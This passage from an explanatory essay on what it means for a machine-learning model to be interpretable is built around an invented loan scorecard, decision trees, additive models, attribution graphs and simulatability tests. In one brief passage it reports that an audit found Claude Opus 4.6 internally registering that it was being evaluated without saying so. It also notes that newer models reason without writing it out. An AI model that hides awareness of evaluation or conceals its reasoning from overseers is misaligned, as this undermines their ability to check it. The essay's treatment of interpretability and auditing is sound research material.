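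The committee's scorecard fails Lipton's test because nobody understands the procedure that produced the points, but it passes Belle and Papantonis's because anyone can follow the path from the application to the score. Their test is also meant to exclude neural networks, yet a mathematician can inspect every step of a published network, since each is ordinary arithmetic. The test therefore needs a reason beyond an open process to exclude the network. Belle and Papantonis mention the difficulty of training such networks, which brings back Lipton's criterion.

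People who agree that algorithmic transparency concerns training can still disagree about whether deep networks have it. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophy paper, only the trained network is opaque. Its training is algorithmically transparent, and students in introductory courses often program it themselves. Lipton concludes the opposite about training, but the difference isn't really about the facts. Students can know each step of the training procedure without knowing why it works so well or whether it will work next time.

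*Contextual Trust* (2023) describes a scheme from the philosopher Creel that avoids some of this confusion. Functional transparency covers a system's high-level rules, including the training procedure and what the system learned. Structural transparency covers how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency covers what happened on a particular occasion, including the data that went in. Run transparency would matter most to an applicant whose credit record wrongly lists a missed payment. The scorecard could pass all three of Lipton's tests without revealing the error, because the error is in the applicant's record rather than the model.

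### Linear models, trees and loan officers

Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent, in his sense, than a compact neural network. This undermines the common claim that linear models, rules and decision trees are interpretable by nature. The scorecard with 4,000 features is one such linear model. A neural network with a single unit, by contrast, can compute the same formula as a four-feature logistic regression, and the officer could follow it just as easily.

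Lipton also describes a trade-off between decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work with nearly raw data. A bank might therefore choose between a linear model with obscure inputs and a network with familiar ones. But the network is more decomposable only in its inputs, because its millions of weights and intermediate calculations still lack the plain meanings that Lipton's definition also requires.

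Belle and Papantonis defend the usual labels as a convention that reflects what people build. Few real applications use a neural network with only one unit, so in practice the name is a fair warning that a model will be hard to follow. The name "decision tree" is a less reliable sign that a model will be easy to follow, because trees can grow large. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), on models for financial decisions, notes that trees, lists of rules and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. A bank that wants a model its officers can follow should therefore limit the model's size and check its features, as well as choose the right family.

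Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three properties. Suppose an experienced officer reads the file and refuses the loan without using a scorecard. Nobody can step through what happened in the officer's brain, assign a plain meaning to each part of it, or prove that the same career would have taught another officer the same judgement. The officer can offer a post-hoc explanation, but it may be inaccurate. Lipton points to research on admissions, where attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

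A bank that replaces an officer with a black box doesn't lose any transparency in Lipton's sense, because the officer had none. Banks still have reason to expect more of models than of people. One model may decide every application the bank receives, so a flaw in it affects far more people than one officer's prejudice would. The bank can also choose a simpler model to make the mechanism easier to understand, an option it doesn't have with an officer's brain.

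### When a bank and a researcher both promise transparency

Banks generally use "transparency" differently. In NatWest Group's *Harnessing the potential of AI in banking*, being transparent means telling customers and others why the bank holds data and what it uses the data for. The ability to explain decisions is a separate principle, which NatWest Group's *Upholding ethical use of AI and data management* extends to explaining them to customers. HSBC (2024) likewise promises to be transparent about how it uses customers' data and lists explainable AI elsewhere. Belle and Papantonis, whose work NatWest supported, instead define transparency as a human-level understanding of a model's inner workings.

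Suppose a researcher builds the example scorecard and tells the bank that the scorecard is transparent, meaning that an officer can follow it. The bank says on its website that it is transparent, meaning that it tells customers which data it uses. Both statements are true, but an applicant who reads them together would reasonably expect to see the points and the cut-off, which neither the researcher nor the bank has promised to show.

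The misunderstanding can also hurt the bank. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of large language models, counts disclosed parameters and documentation as transparency and treats interpretability as a separate quality. If a bank asked a supplier who uses the terms this way for a "transparent" loan model, it could receive a huge, well-documented network and not notice the problem until a refused applicant asked for a reason. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) uses both senses within a few paragraphs, describing transparency first as making a system's inner workings understandable and then as openness about the inputs and decisions that precede training.

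"Algorithmic transparency" is even easier to misread, because it has an official meaning in Britain. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* defines it as "being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions", and central government departments must publish records of the tools they use. A department could publish an exemplary record about a deep neural network, even though such networks lack algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense.

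Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable specify which definition they mean. The researcher could promise that an officer can work out any applicant's score by hand in two minutes, which an officer could check by timing the calculation. The bank could promise to send every refused applicant their points and the cut-off, which an applicant could check by reading the letter.

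## Interpretability as a simple model or a pathway that can be drawn

A developer usually has to choose a loan model's form before any loan officer has tried to follow the model. Many researchers therefore define interpretability by the model's form, which they can inspect without asking anyone. They look for a model simple enough to hold in mind and a path from input to output that somebody can show as a diagram, a chart or a worked sum.

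A model small enough to remember is also small enough to draw, but a person can trace one path through a model that is far too big to remember. The invented scorecard doesn't show this difference because it can be both remembered and traced, while larger models can often only be traced.

### Counting the parts

People measure simplicity by counting a model's parts, and the parts they count depend on the kind of model. In a linear model such as a logistic regression, they count the non-zero coefficients, or weights, because a feature with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. A linear model with few non-zero weights is called "sparse". In a set of rules, they count the rules and the conditions in each one. In a decision tree, they count the endpoints, called leaves, and the questions on the longest path, called the tree's depth.

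These counts can give very different numbers for models that behave identically. A developer could rewrite the invented scorecard as rules or as a tree without changing a single decision:

| Form | How the bank decides | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Add and subtract the points, then compare the total with 40 | 4 non-zero weights |
| Rules | Approve if (1) the ratio is 40% or less and there are no missed payments; or (2) the ratio is 40% or less, there is exactly one missed payment, card balances are 75% or less and the oldest account is at least five years old; or (3) the ratio is above 40%, there are no missed payments, card balances are 75% or less and the oldest account is at least five years old. Otherwise refuse | 3 rules, 10 conditions |
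| Decision tree | Ask about the ratio, then missed payments, then (only if still undecided) card balances and the oldest account | 8 questions, 9 leaves, depth 5 |

Three being less than four is a poor reason to call the rules simpler than the scorecard. Billa and colleagues used sparsity and tree size as stand-ins for interpretability when they compared 16 methods, but they also held that no consistent, objective comparison is possible across different kinds of model. A bank can use the counts to choose between two trees or between two scorecards, but it needs some other reason to choose between a tree and a scorecard.

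Small models take more work to build. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of open problems in the field, describe training as a search for the model that minimises

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

subject to any fixed limits, such as a maximum number of features. The loss measures how badly the model fits past cases, and C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a model that is easier to follow. Suppose the penalty is the number of features and C is 0.005. The four-feature scorecard has an average loss of 0.520, and adding a fifth feature, the number of recent credit applications, would lower that to 0.517. The totals are 0.520 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.540 and 0.517 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.542, so the search keeps four features.

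The difficulty is the number of candidates. A bank with 40 possible features can pick four of them in 91,390 ways and ten of them in about 848 million, before it has considered how many points to give each one. Trees pose a similar problem. The ordinary method picks the best question at each step without looking ahead, so it can end up with a larger tree than it needed. One of the methods Billa and colleagues tested instead searches for a tree that is provably the best under its size penalty, and usually finds a smaller one.

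Besides being easier to read, a model with few variables is less exposed to data-entry errors. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 variables, and Rudin and colleagues report that typing errors in them have influenced outcomes. If each entry in a file had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of files with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with about 4% of files with four entries. The applicant whose credit record wrongly lists a missed payment would have far more entries to check under the larger model.

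### Ten questions out of 1,023

The refused applicant's path through the tree starts at a box that checks whether the debt-to-income ratio is above 40%. The applicant's ratio is 46%, so the path follows the "yes" arrow to a box that checks for missed payments in the last 24 months. The applicant missed one, so the next "yes" arrow leads to "refuse". The path doesn't reach the boxes for card balances or the age of the oldest account.

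If the credit bureau removes the missed payment, the path follows the "no" arrow instead. It then goes through the checks on card balances (60%, so not above 75%) and the oldest account (seven years, so at least five) and ends at "approve".

The officer could draw either path on the back of an envelope, but the tree's path to refusal doesn't show how close the decision was. The scorecard's sum does, putting the applicant 12 points short with the old account already counted in their favour. Even when two models make the same decisions and are both easy to display, one display can be more informative than the other.

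A full tree of depth d, in which every path has d yes-or-no questions, has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 questions in total. Each extra level adds one question to an applicant's path and doubles the number of leaves. A tree of depth 3 has 8 leaves and 7 questions, which fit on a page. The tree with 1,024 leaves has a depth of 10 and 1,023 questions.

An applicant to a bank with the deeper tree faces only 10 of those questions, or about 1%. Reading every path at ten seconds each would take the officer nearly three hours, and the officer would forget the early paths long before the end. The officer also could not easily say how the bank treats people with heavy debts in general, because the ratio might come up in hundreds of places, with a threshold of 40% in one branch and 52% in another, depending on the earlier answers.

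Rudin and colleagues distinguish models whose full calculations people can understand from models where people can understand only the predictions. The ten-level tree is the second kind. For data like a loan file, where each feature means something on its own, they generally prefer the first kind.

Depth alone can make a tree look more complex than it is, because real trees are rarely full. The tree equivalent to the scorecard has a depth of 5, which would allow 32 leaves, but it has only 9 because most of its paths end early. Reports of a tree's size should therefore give both its depth and its number of leaves.

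### Models made of curves

An additive model separates the two requirements in a different way. It has the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where b is a starting value, each x is a feature, and each f is a function that turns one feature into a number of points. The scorecard is a plain example. Its b is 50, and its function for the debt-to-income ratio is a step, worth 0 points up to 40% and −20 points above that. An applicant at 41% therefore scores 20 points less than one at 40%, although the two are almost equally indebted.

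Other additive models replace the steps with curves learned from data. Suppose the curve for the ratio subtracts 5 points at 35%, 12 at 40%, 20 at 46% and 26 at 55%. The officer finds 46% along the bottom of the chart and reads off −20. The chart shows everything the model does with the ratio, because a ratio of 46% subtracts 20 points whatever else is in the file. Billa and colleagues tested two such methods. One, the Interpretable Generalized Additive Neural Network, uses neural networks to learn the curves, but people can still read the resulting model from charts.

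A model with 60 features would have 60 charts. The officer could look up the applicant's points on each and add them, and a printout could list the largest deductions first. Such a model is easy to display, but it isn't simple, because nobody could keep 60 curves in mind or guess a stranger's score by thinking about them.

The charts work only if the features don't interact. If a missed payment predicts default much more strongly among people with heavy debts, separate curves for debts and missed payments can't represent that. The developer can add a function of both features and draw it as a map, with the ratio along one side, missed payments along the other and shading for the points. But 60 features make 1,770 possible pairs, and a function of three features would need a stack of maps. Rudin and colleagues therefore suggest additive models for data in which at most two features interact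 at a time, and trees or rules for categories that combine in more complicated ways.

### Constraints suited to the field

Features of a model's form other than its size and display can also help a reader. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints specific to its field of use, which make the model, its predictions or the data easier to understand. These constraints can include sparsity, building the model from separable parts, basing predictions on comparisons with past cases, obeying the laws of physics, and preferring some features over others.

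One constraint on their list, monotonicity, is especially useful in lending. It requires the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises, so that predicted risk, for example, never falls as missed payments increase. Without this constraint, the curve a bank trains for missed payments might take off 12 points for one missed payment, 24 for two, 36 for three and only 30 for four, because a handful of past borrowers with four missed payments happened to repay. An applicant with three missed payments could then gain 6 points by missing another.

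If the bank requires that points never rise as missed payments increase, training might produce a deduction of 35 for both three and four missed payments. The usual counts, such as the number of features and points, stay the same. But the officer can now tell any applicant, without consulting the chart, that another missed payment will never raise their score. The constraint also makes the model consistent with what lenders already believe about risk, so its mistakes are easier to spot.

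The right constraints vary widely between fields. For a loan file, using few features usually makes a model easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues question whether an image classifier would be interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. For photographs, they recommend neural networks that compare an image with earlier examples or keep different concepts in separate parts of the network. Such a network may be enormous, so by the usual measures of size it would be less interpretable than the classifier that uses a few pixels.

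This flexibility makes the definition hard to apply as a test. One bank could call a model interpretable because all 60 of its curves are monotonic, while another could insist on no more than five features, and both would be following Rudin and colleagues. They accept this, and say that no list of interpretability measures could be complete, just as no list of accuracy measures could be. They add that developers may need several rounds of work with experts in the field to find the right definition. A bank that uses this approach should therefore write down its constraints before training the model, so that it can't choose them afterwards to suit the model it has.

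The definition depends on the model's readers as well as its form. Monotonicity counts because it helps people understand the model, and a constraint that helped nobody wouldn't belong on the list. Inspecting the model can't establish whether a constraint helps people understand it.

### Simple rules with bad reasons

Suppose a bank's model refuses every application with an odd reference number. The model is easy to draw as a decision tree with one question and two leaves, but its rule is absurd. One might conclude that interpretability requires a sensible feature as well as a simple form.

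That would be too strict a use of the word. The officer can follow this model, and anyone who sees it will know at once not to use it. Rudin and colleagues stress that interpretable models don't necessarily produce trust. They let people decide whether to trust a model, and sometimes people should decide not to. The odd-number rule lacks a justification, as did MYCIN's rule about tetracycline.

A proxy is a more serious problem because it looks reasonable. It is a feature that stands in for something else, often something the bank is not allowed to use. Suppose a small tree refuses applicants who have lived at their address for less than two years. A short stay could be a sign of financial instability, but young people and recent immigrants also move more often. The officer can read every question in the tree without learning how much of the rule's predictive power comes from age or origin,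 because that depends on who lives where and for how long, which the tree doesn't show. The bank would have to compare refusals and error rates across groups to find out.

Developers can also lower the counts by moving the complexity into an obscure feature. If a bank combines ten facts into one "stability index" and asks a single question about it, the tree has a depth of 1. Any limit on size should therefore also apply to the formulas behind the features.

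### A pathway through a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to draw pathways through models that are far too large to hold in mind. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A diagram of a network's neurons, its small calculating units, can be hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this problem. They train a second network, the "replacement model", to imitate much of the original's calculation with units that more often correspond to a recognisable concept. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest replacement had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active on an average token. (The researchers call these units "features", but they are parts of the network's internal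 calculation, unlike the input features of a loan model.)

For a particular prompt, the researchers then compute how much each active unit contributes to each later one:

contribution = activity of the earlier unit × weight of the connection

The contributions going into a unit add up to its total input, much as the lines of the scorecard add up to 28. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows between units, from the words of the prompt to the next token, to form an "attribution graph". Where the replacement model fails to match the original, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference but has no interpretation.

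*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check that the Texas step was real, the researchers suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated units for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

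This is good evidence that the original model used the step in the drawing, at least for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The drawings also show how display and simplicity can conflict. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least. The reduced graph often still has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of arrows. For one prompt asking for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four levels of cutting. Their completeness score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of the input to the important parts of the graph comes from units rather than errors or omitted parts.

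| Units and other nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could probably take in 27 nodes with some effort, but a drawing that small loses much of what the larger one explained. The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group related units by hand and label the groups. The labels can be wrong, even for two-digit addition, where the researchers could check every case. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had taken a unit to represent a sum ending in 5 when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 being added.

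### What the graphs leave out

Some of the gaps are in the part of the calculation that a reader wants to see. Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in the text, and the 2025 graphs include the information that moved but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to units marking B as the correct option, but did not explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the graphs, introduced a method that explains attention patterns and adds them to the graphs, which narrowed this gap.

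Error nodes can hide even more. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a garbled request to write malicious software, it refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal to its source because almost everything in the graph at the garbled words was error. The graphs also show only active units by default, so they can omit a unit whose suppression allowed the model to answer.

Finally, the replacement model might reach the same output by a different route from the original. The researchers test for this by changing units and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions, which are reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model.

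Suppose a bank gave the applicant's file to a language model, which recommended refusal, and a researcher drew a graph leading from "46%" to units for heavy debt and then to "refuse". If suppressing the debt units reversed the recommendation, the officer would have good reason to think that the debts mattered. But the officer couldn't rule out that the applicant's name had mattered too, because its influence might run through an error node or a part of the graph that the researcher had cut. With the scorecard, the officer can rule this out because there is no line for the name.

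An attribution graph is therefore a pathway in a weaker sense than a path through a decision tree. It can support the claim that something contributed to an output, which makes the output more interpretable, but it can't yet support the claim that nothing else did. A refused applicant may care at least as much about whether anything else contributed to the denial.

### From complete mechanisms to partial ones

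Anthropic's priorities have since moved away from complete pathways. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim was historically to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

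One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Investigators also increasingly need to know what was happening inside a model when it misbehaved. For both purposes, a partial account is more useful than a full one that comes too late.

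Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Since two leading teams have changed course, a bank shouldn't plan on having a complete pathway soon, though one may still be possible.

Some newer methods don't draw a pathway. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a second to reconstruct that state from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the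 model's internal state indicated that it was being evaluated, but its output didn't mention this. The method produces a readable sentence about one moment in the calculation, but doesn't show how the model got there, and the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. If interpretability requires a simple model or a pathway that can be drawn, the method makes the model no more interpretable. That definition seems too strict, since the auditors learned something true about the model.

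Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic about interpreting the network itself. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Cammarata, who also worked on that study, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this is right, researchers could draw pathways through the original network instead of through a replacement, which would remove one major source of doubt about the drawings.

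Accurately describing millions of neurons would not make the network simple. The list of descriptions would have the same problem as the scorecard with 4,000 plainly named features, on a much larger scale.

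## Interpretability as what a person can predict

A bank could find out whether its loan officers will understand a model by giving them some applications and asking what the model will decide. It can't find this out by counting the model's rules or weights. If interpretability is judged this way, it depends on the reader as well as the model, so the same scorecard can be interpretable to an officer but not to an applicant.

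### Definitions that start with the reader

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable when people can predict its output accurately and quickly. *Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, credits them with a looser version that leaves out speed, in which a person can "consistently predict the model's result". An officer with the 4,000-feature scorecard could predict every decision, but each would take more than 11 hours, so the scorecard is interpretable only under the textbook's version.

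Kim and colleagues tested their definition in a pilot study in which four people sorted pictures of animals into groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, after seeing examples of each group. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results in slides that share the paper's title. People who saw typical examples and some unusual ones were right 87.5% of the time and took 1.37 minutes per question. With typical examples alone, they were right 75% of the time and took 1.04 minutes. The definition doesn't determine which display is more interpretable, because people were more accurate with the first and faster with the second. Jitkrittum questions the number of participants, and four is far too few to rank the displays.

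In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) treats interpretability as more than prediction. He adopts a definition from Biran and Cotton, under which a model is more interpretable the better an observer can "understand the cause of a decision". He also reports that people rarely want every cause. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and the answer depends on the alternative they have in mind.

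Suppose the applicant's sister has the same figures but no missed payment. She scores 50 − 20 + 10 = 40, and the bank approves her loan. If the applicant asks why the bank approved their sister but refused them, the answer is the missed payment, since both have a debt-to-income ratio of 46%. Suppose instead that the bank approved the applicant last year, when the missed payment was already on file but the ratio was 38%. If the applicant asks what has changed, the answer is the ratio. The calculation behind the refusal is the same in both cases, so an officer who can recite it may still need to ask which comparison the applicant means.

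Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability broadly, as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Their main contribution is to sort the evidence for it into three levels:

| Level | What it involves | Example for the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real people doing the real task | Officers use the scorecard on live applications, and the bank counts the file errors they catch |
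| Human-grounded | Real people doing a simplified task | Volunteers predict the scorecard's decisions on invented applications |
| Functionally grounded | A formal measure, with no people | A developer counts the features |

Developers' counts of rules, leaves and weights are functionally grounded measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measures reflect how well people understand a model. They also want claims to match the evidence. A bank that has only counted features can say that its scorecard is small, but not that its officers understand it.

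### Scoring the guesses

The usual measure of simulatability is the share of cases in which a person's guess matches the model's output:

simulatability = matching guesses ÷ all guesses

In this sense, a model can be interpretable even when its decisions are wrong, because a person only has to predict them. If the credit record wrongly lists a missed payment and the scorecard refuses the loan, an officer who predicted "refuse" predicted correctly. Likewise, if a model refused every application with an odd reference number, anyone who knew that rule could predict all of its decisions.

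A simulatability score means little without the score from the best simple guess. Suppose an officer studies the scorecard for ten minutes, then predicts 20 of its decisions from memory and gets 17 right, or 85%. If 14 of those decisions were refusals, someone who knew nothing about the scorecard and always guessed "refuse" would have scored 70%. The officer's understanding therefore added 3 correct predictions, or 15 percentage points. If 19 of the decisions had been refusals, always guessing "refuse" would have scored 95%, which is better than the officer did.

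Twenty cases are also too few for a firm conclusion. Someone with a 70% chance of predicting each decision correctly would get 17 or more right about one time in nine.

*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that FICO judged with a similar measure. Entrants built models from real applications for home equity credit lines. FICO then showed data scientists the explanations without the models' predictions and asked them to predict the outputs. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%, which gives explicit weights to Kim and colleagues' two requirements. IBM Research won with a model of two rules, each with three conditions. The model predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The data scientists knew the field, though, so the result doesn't show whether a loan applicant could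 have followed the rules.

### Predicting what a change would do

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish two tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would change it. In a related test, the person predicts what the model will do when one input is changed.

People can be good at the first task and bad at the others. Suppose an officer has noticed that the bank usually refuses people with a missed payment, and predicts decisions from that fact alone. The officer correctly predicts that the bank will refuse this applicant. But if the applicant asks what would happen with a ratio of 38%, the officer predicts another refusal, even though the applicant would score 48 points and get the loan. The applicant might then give up on paying off the debt, when paying it off would have led to an approval.

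Questions about changes are also closer to Miller's definition. He describes Halpern and Pearl's formal account of causation, in which, roughly, something caused an event if the event would not have happened without it. On that account, the missed payment and the ratio each caused the refusal, because changing either one leads to approval. The card balances did not cause it, because lowering them would add no points.

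These cause the bank's decision, but they may not cause default. Zhou and Danks (2020) give a medical example in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*. Changing a recorded symptom might change a program's diagnosis, but treating the symptom wouldn't cure the disease.

### Four readers of one refusal

Zhou and Danks use "intelligibility" as a general term for interpretability, explainability and similar properties. They argue that no model is intelligible in isolation, because what people need to understand depends on their goals. They describe three kinds of intelligibility, for people affected by a system, people who use it and people who build or modify it.

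The refused applicant can change only what goes into the model, so they need to know which changes would change the decision. The loan officer needs to know what the score is for and when to distrust it. For example, if few past borrowers had a credit history shorter than a year, the officer should be cautious about scores for applicants with such short histories. A model validator, who checks models that another team at the bank built, needs to know how the model works inside and how the developers trained it. Zhou and Danks sort people by goal rather than job title, so they would class the validator with the engineers.

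Defining interpretability as what a person can predict fits regulators less well. Arya and colleagues suggest that regulators want to understand how the whole system behaves, to check that it complies with the law. An examiner might never need to predict a particular applicant's result.

| Reader | Goal | A question the reader should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Get a loan next time | Would the bank approve me if my ratio fell to 38%? |
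| Loan officer | Use the score properly | For which applicants is the score unreliable? |
| Model validator | Find and fix faults | How would the other points change if we dropped the ratio and retrained? |
| Regulator | Check compliance | Which groups does the model refuse more often? |

IBM Research designed its explanation software around such differences. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents the software, uses a loan example. A loan officer checking a recommendation sees similar past applicants who received the same decision. A refused applicant sees a few factors they could change. A bank executive gets a simpler approximation of the model, to judge whether the model's reasons are generally sound. An online demonstration also presents a credit application from the viewpoints of three types of reader.

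None of these explanations would serve everyone. The past cases might reassure the officer without showing the applicant what to do next, and the applicant's list contains little about how the bank treats other people. A bank that reports one simulatability score for its model therefore has to say who took the test and what they had to predict.

A bank may also have to disclose less to explain a model to applicants than to explain it to validators. Zhou and Danks note that only engineers need the confidential details of how a system works, although a model as simple as the scorecard is hard to keep secret.

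### Good guesses without understanding

One objection is that people can predict a model without understanding it. A loan officer who has watched thousands of decisions may reliably predict new ones without being able to state a rule behind them. Zhou and Danks count this as a kind of intelligibility, as long as it helps the officer use the model well.

They even accept that false statements can make a system more intelligible. Suppose the bank tells its officers that the scorecard refuses everyone with a ratio above 40%. If most people with heavy debts also have another problem in their file, officers who believe it will predict most decisions correctly, and the rule is easier to remember than the points. But it gives the wrong answer for the applicant's sister, whose loan the bank approved with a ratio of 46%. A false rule like this works best when exceptions are rare, and it may harm an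 applicant who is one of them.

An officer might also predict the model's decisions well by ignoring the model and judging who will repay, because the two will usually agree if both are good at this. The bank can check by asking a second group of officers to make the same predictions without seeing the scorecard. If they do as well as the first group, seeing the scorecard didn't help the first group predict. The bank can also include more cases that the model gets wrong, and cases where a popular rule of thumb disagrees with the model. These precautions make it much harder to score well without understanding the model, though they don't prove understanding.

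### Readers with different abilities

The score also depends on who takes the test. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that people with a background in science or technology may understand such tools better than others, and that researchers often recruit them for convenience. Even phrases meant for lay readers, such as "false alarms" and "missed cases", can confuse some people. A bank that tested its refusal letter on its own analysts could easily overestimate how many applicants would understand it.

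Expertise can affect which model is best for a person, as well as how well they predict its output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they already know. An experienced loan officer might find a scorecard with twelve familiar features easier to trust and predict than one with four, while an applicant would probably prefer the shorter scorecard.

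Interpretability in this sense depends on the reader, but it is still a matter of fact. For example, another bank could check the claim that officers with a year's experience predicted 85% of decisions.

### The cost of testing people

Researchers have run a few relevant experiments with people, including one on house prices and one by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on loan decisions. But such experiments are expensive, and a developer comparing hundreds of candidate models could not repeat them for each one.

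One way to save money is to test people once and use their answers to predict how others will do. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online quiz about mathematical formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output and others asked how it behaved as one variable changed. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence, and fitted this model to the results:

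interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Non-arithmetic operations include square roots and sines, and the last term counts cases where one such operation directly contains another. Adding a line to the scorecard means adding a variable, a constant, a multiplication and an addition, which lowers the result by 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. Adding a square root lowers it by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1, more than two extra lines would. A developer who only counted parts would have judged the extra line harder to interpret, because it adds four parts and the square root adds one.

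However, the estimates were off by 26% on average. The respondents also came largely from research institutes and online forums, including one for mathematics enthusiasts, so loan applicants might struggle with different things.

### Language models as stand-in readers

A cheaper option is to replace the people with language models. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConSim* for programs that classify text, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. The language model receives a description of the task and examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicts the outputs for new texts. It receives no explanations for the new texts, because an explanation could give away the answer. The researchers tested 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7, and recommend the method as an approximation that can guide studies with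 people, not replace them.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), found a serious problem. On several datasets, stand-ins matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs after seeing only the task description and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of what the classifier did. The researchers had balanced the test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a stand-in that always gave the correct answer would match only 50% of its outputs. To match more than 70%, the stand-ins must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if they matched all of its correct answers (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

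Explanations added little to these scores for three of the four language models, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another showed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the person being a dentist. The stand-ins scored 0.712 with both. The researchers conclude that the stand-ins probably relied mostly on prior knowledge of the task. Explanations helped more when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance, so the stand-ins sometimes used them.

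Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. If the classifier's answers are "Class 0" and "Class 1", a stand-in can't solve the task directly, but an explanation can reveal which class is which. The researchers tested an "explanation" that only named the class, and it beat every real method.

A bank that used a language model to test its scorecard could run into the first problem. The model might predict that the bank will refuse someone with heavy debts and a missed payment because most lenders would, without using the scorecard. The researchers recommend using several language models and adding cases that the classifier gets wrong. For the bank, useful cases would include people who look like safe borrowers but whom the scorecard refuses.

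### When the model explains itself

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations help readers predict how the model will answer related questions. Readers saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the model's answer. They then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, such as one about a sports car, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

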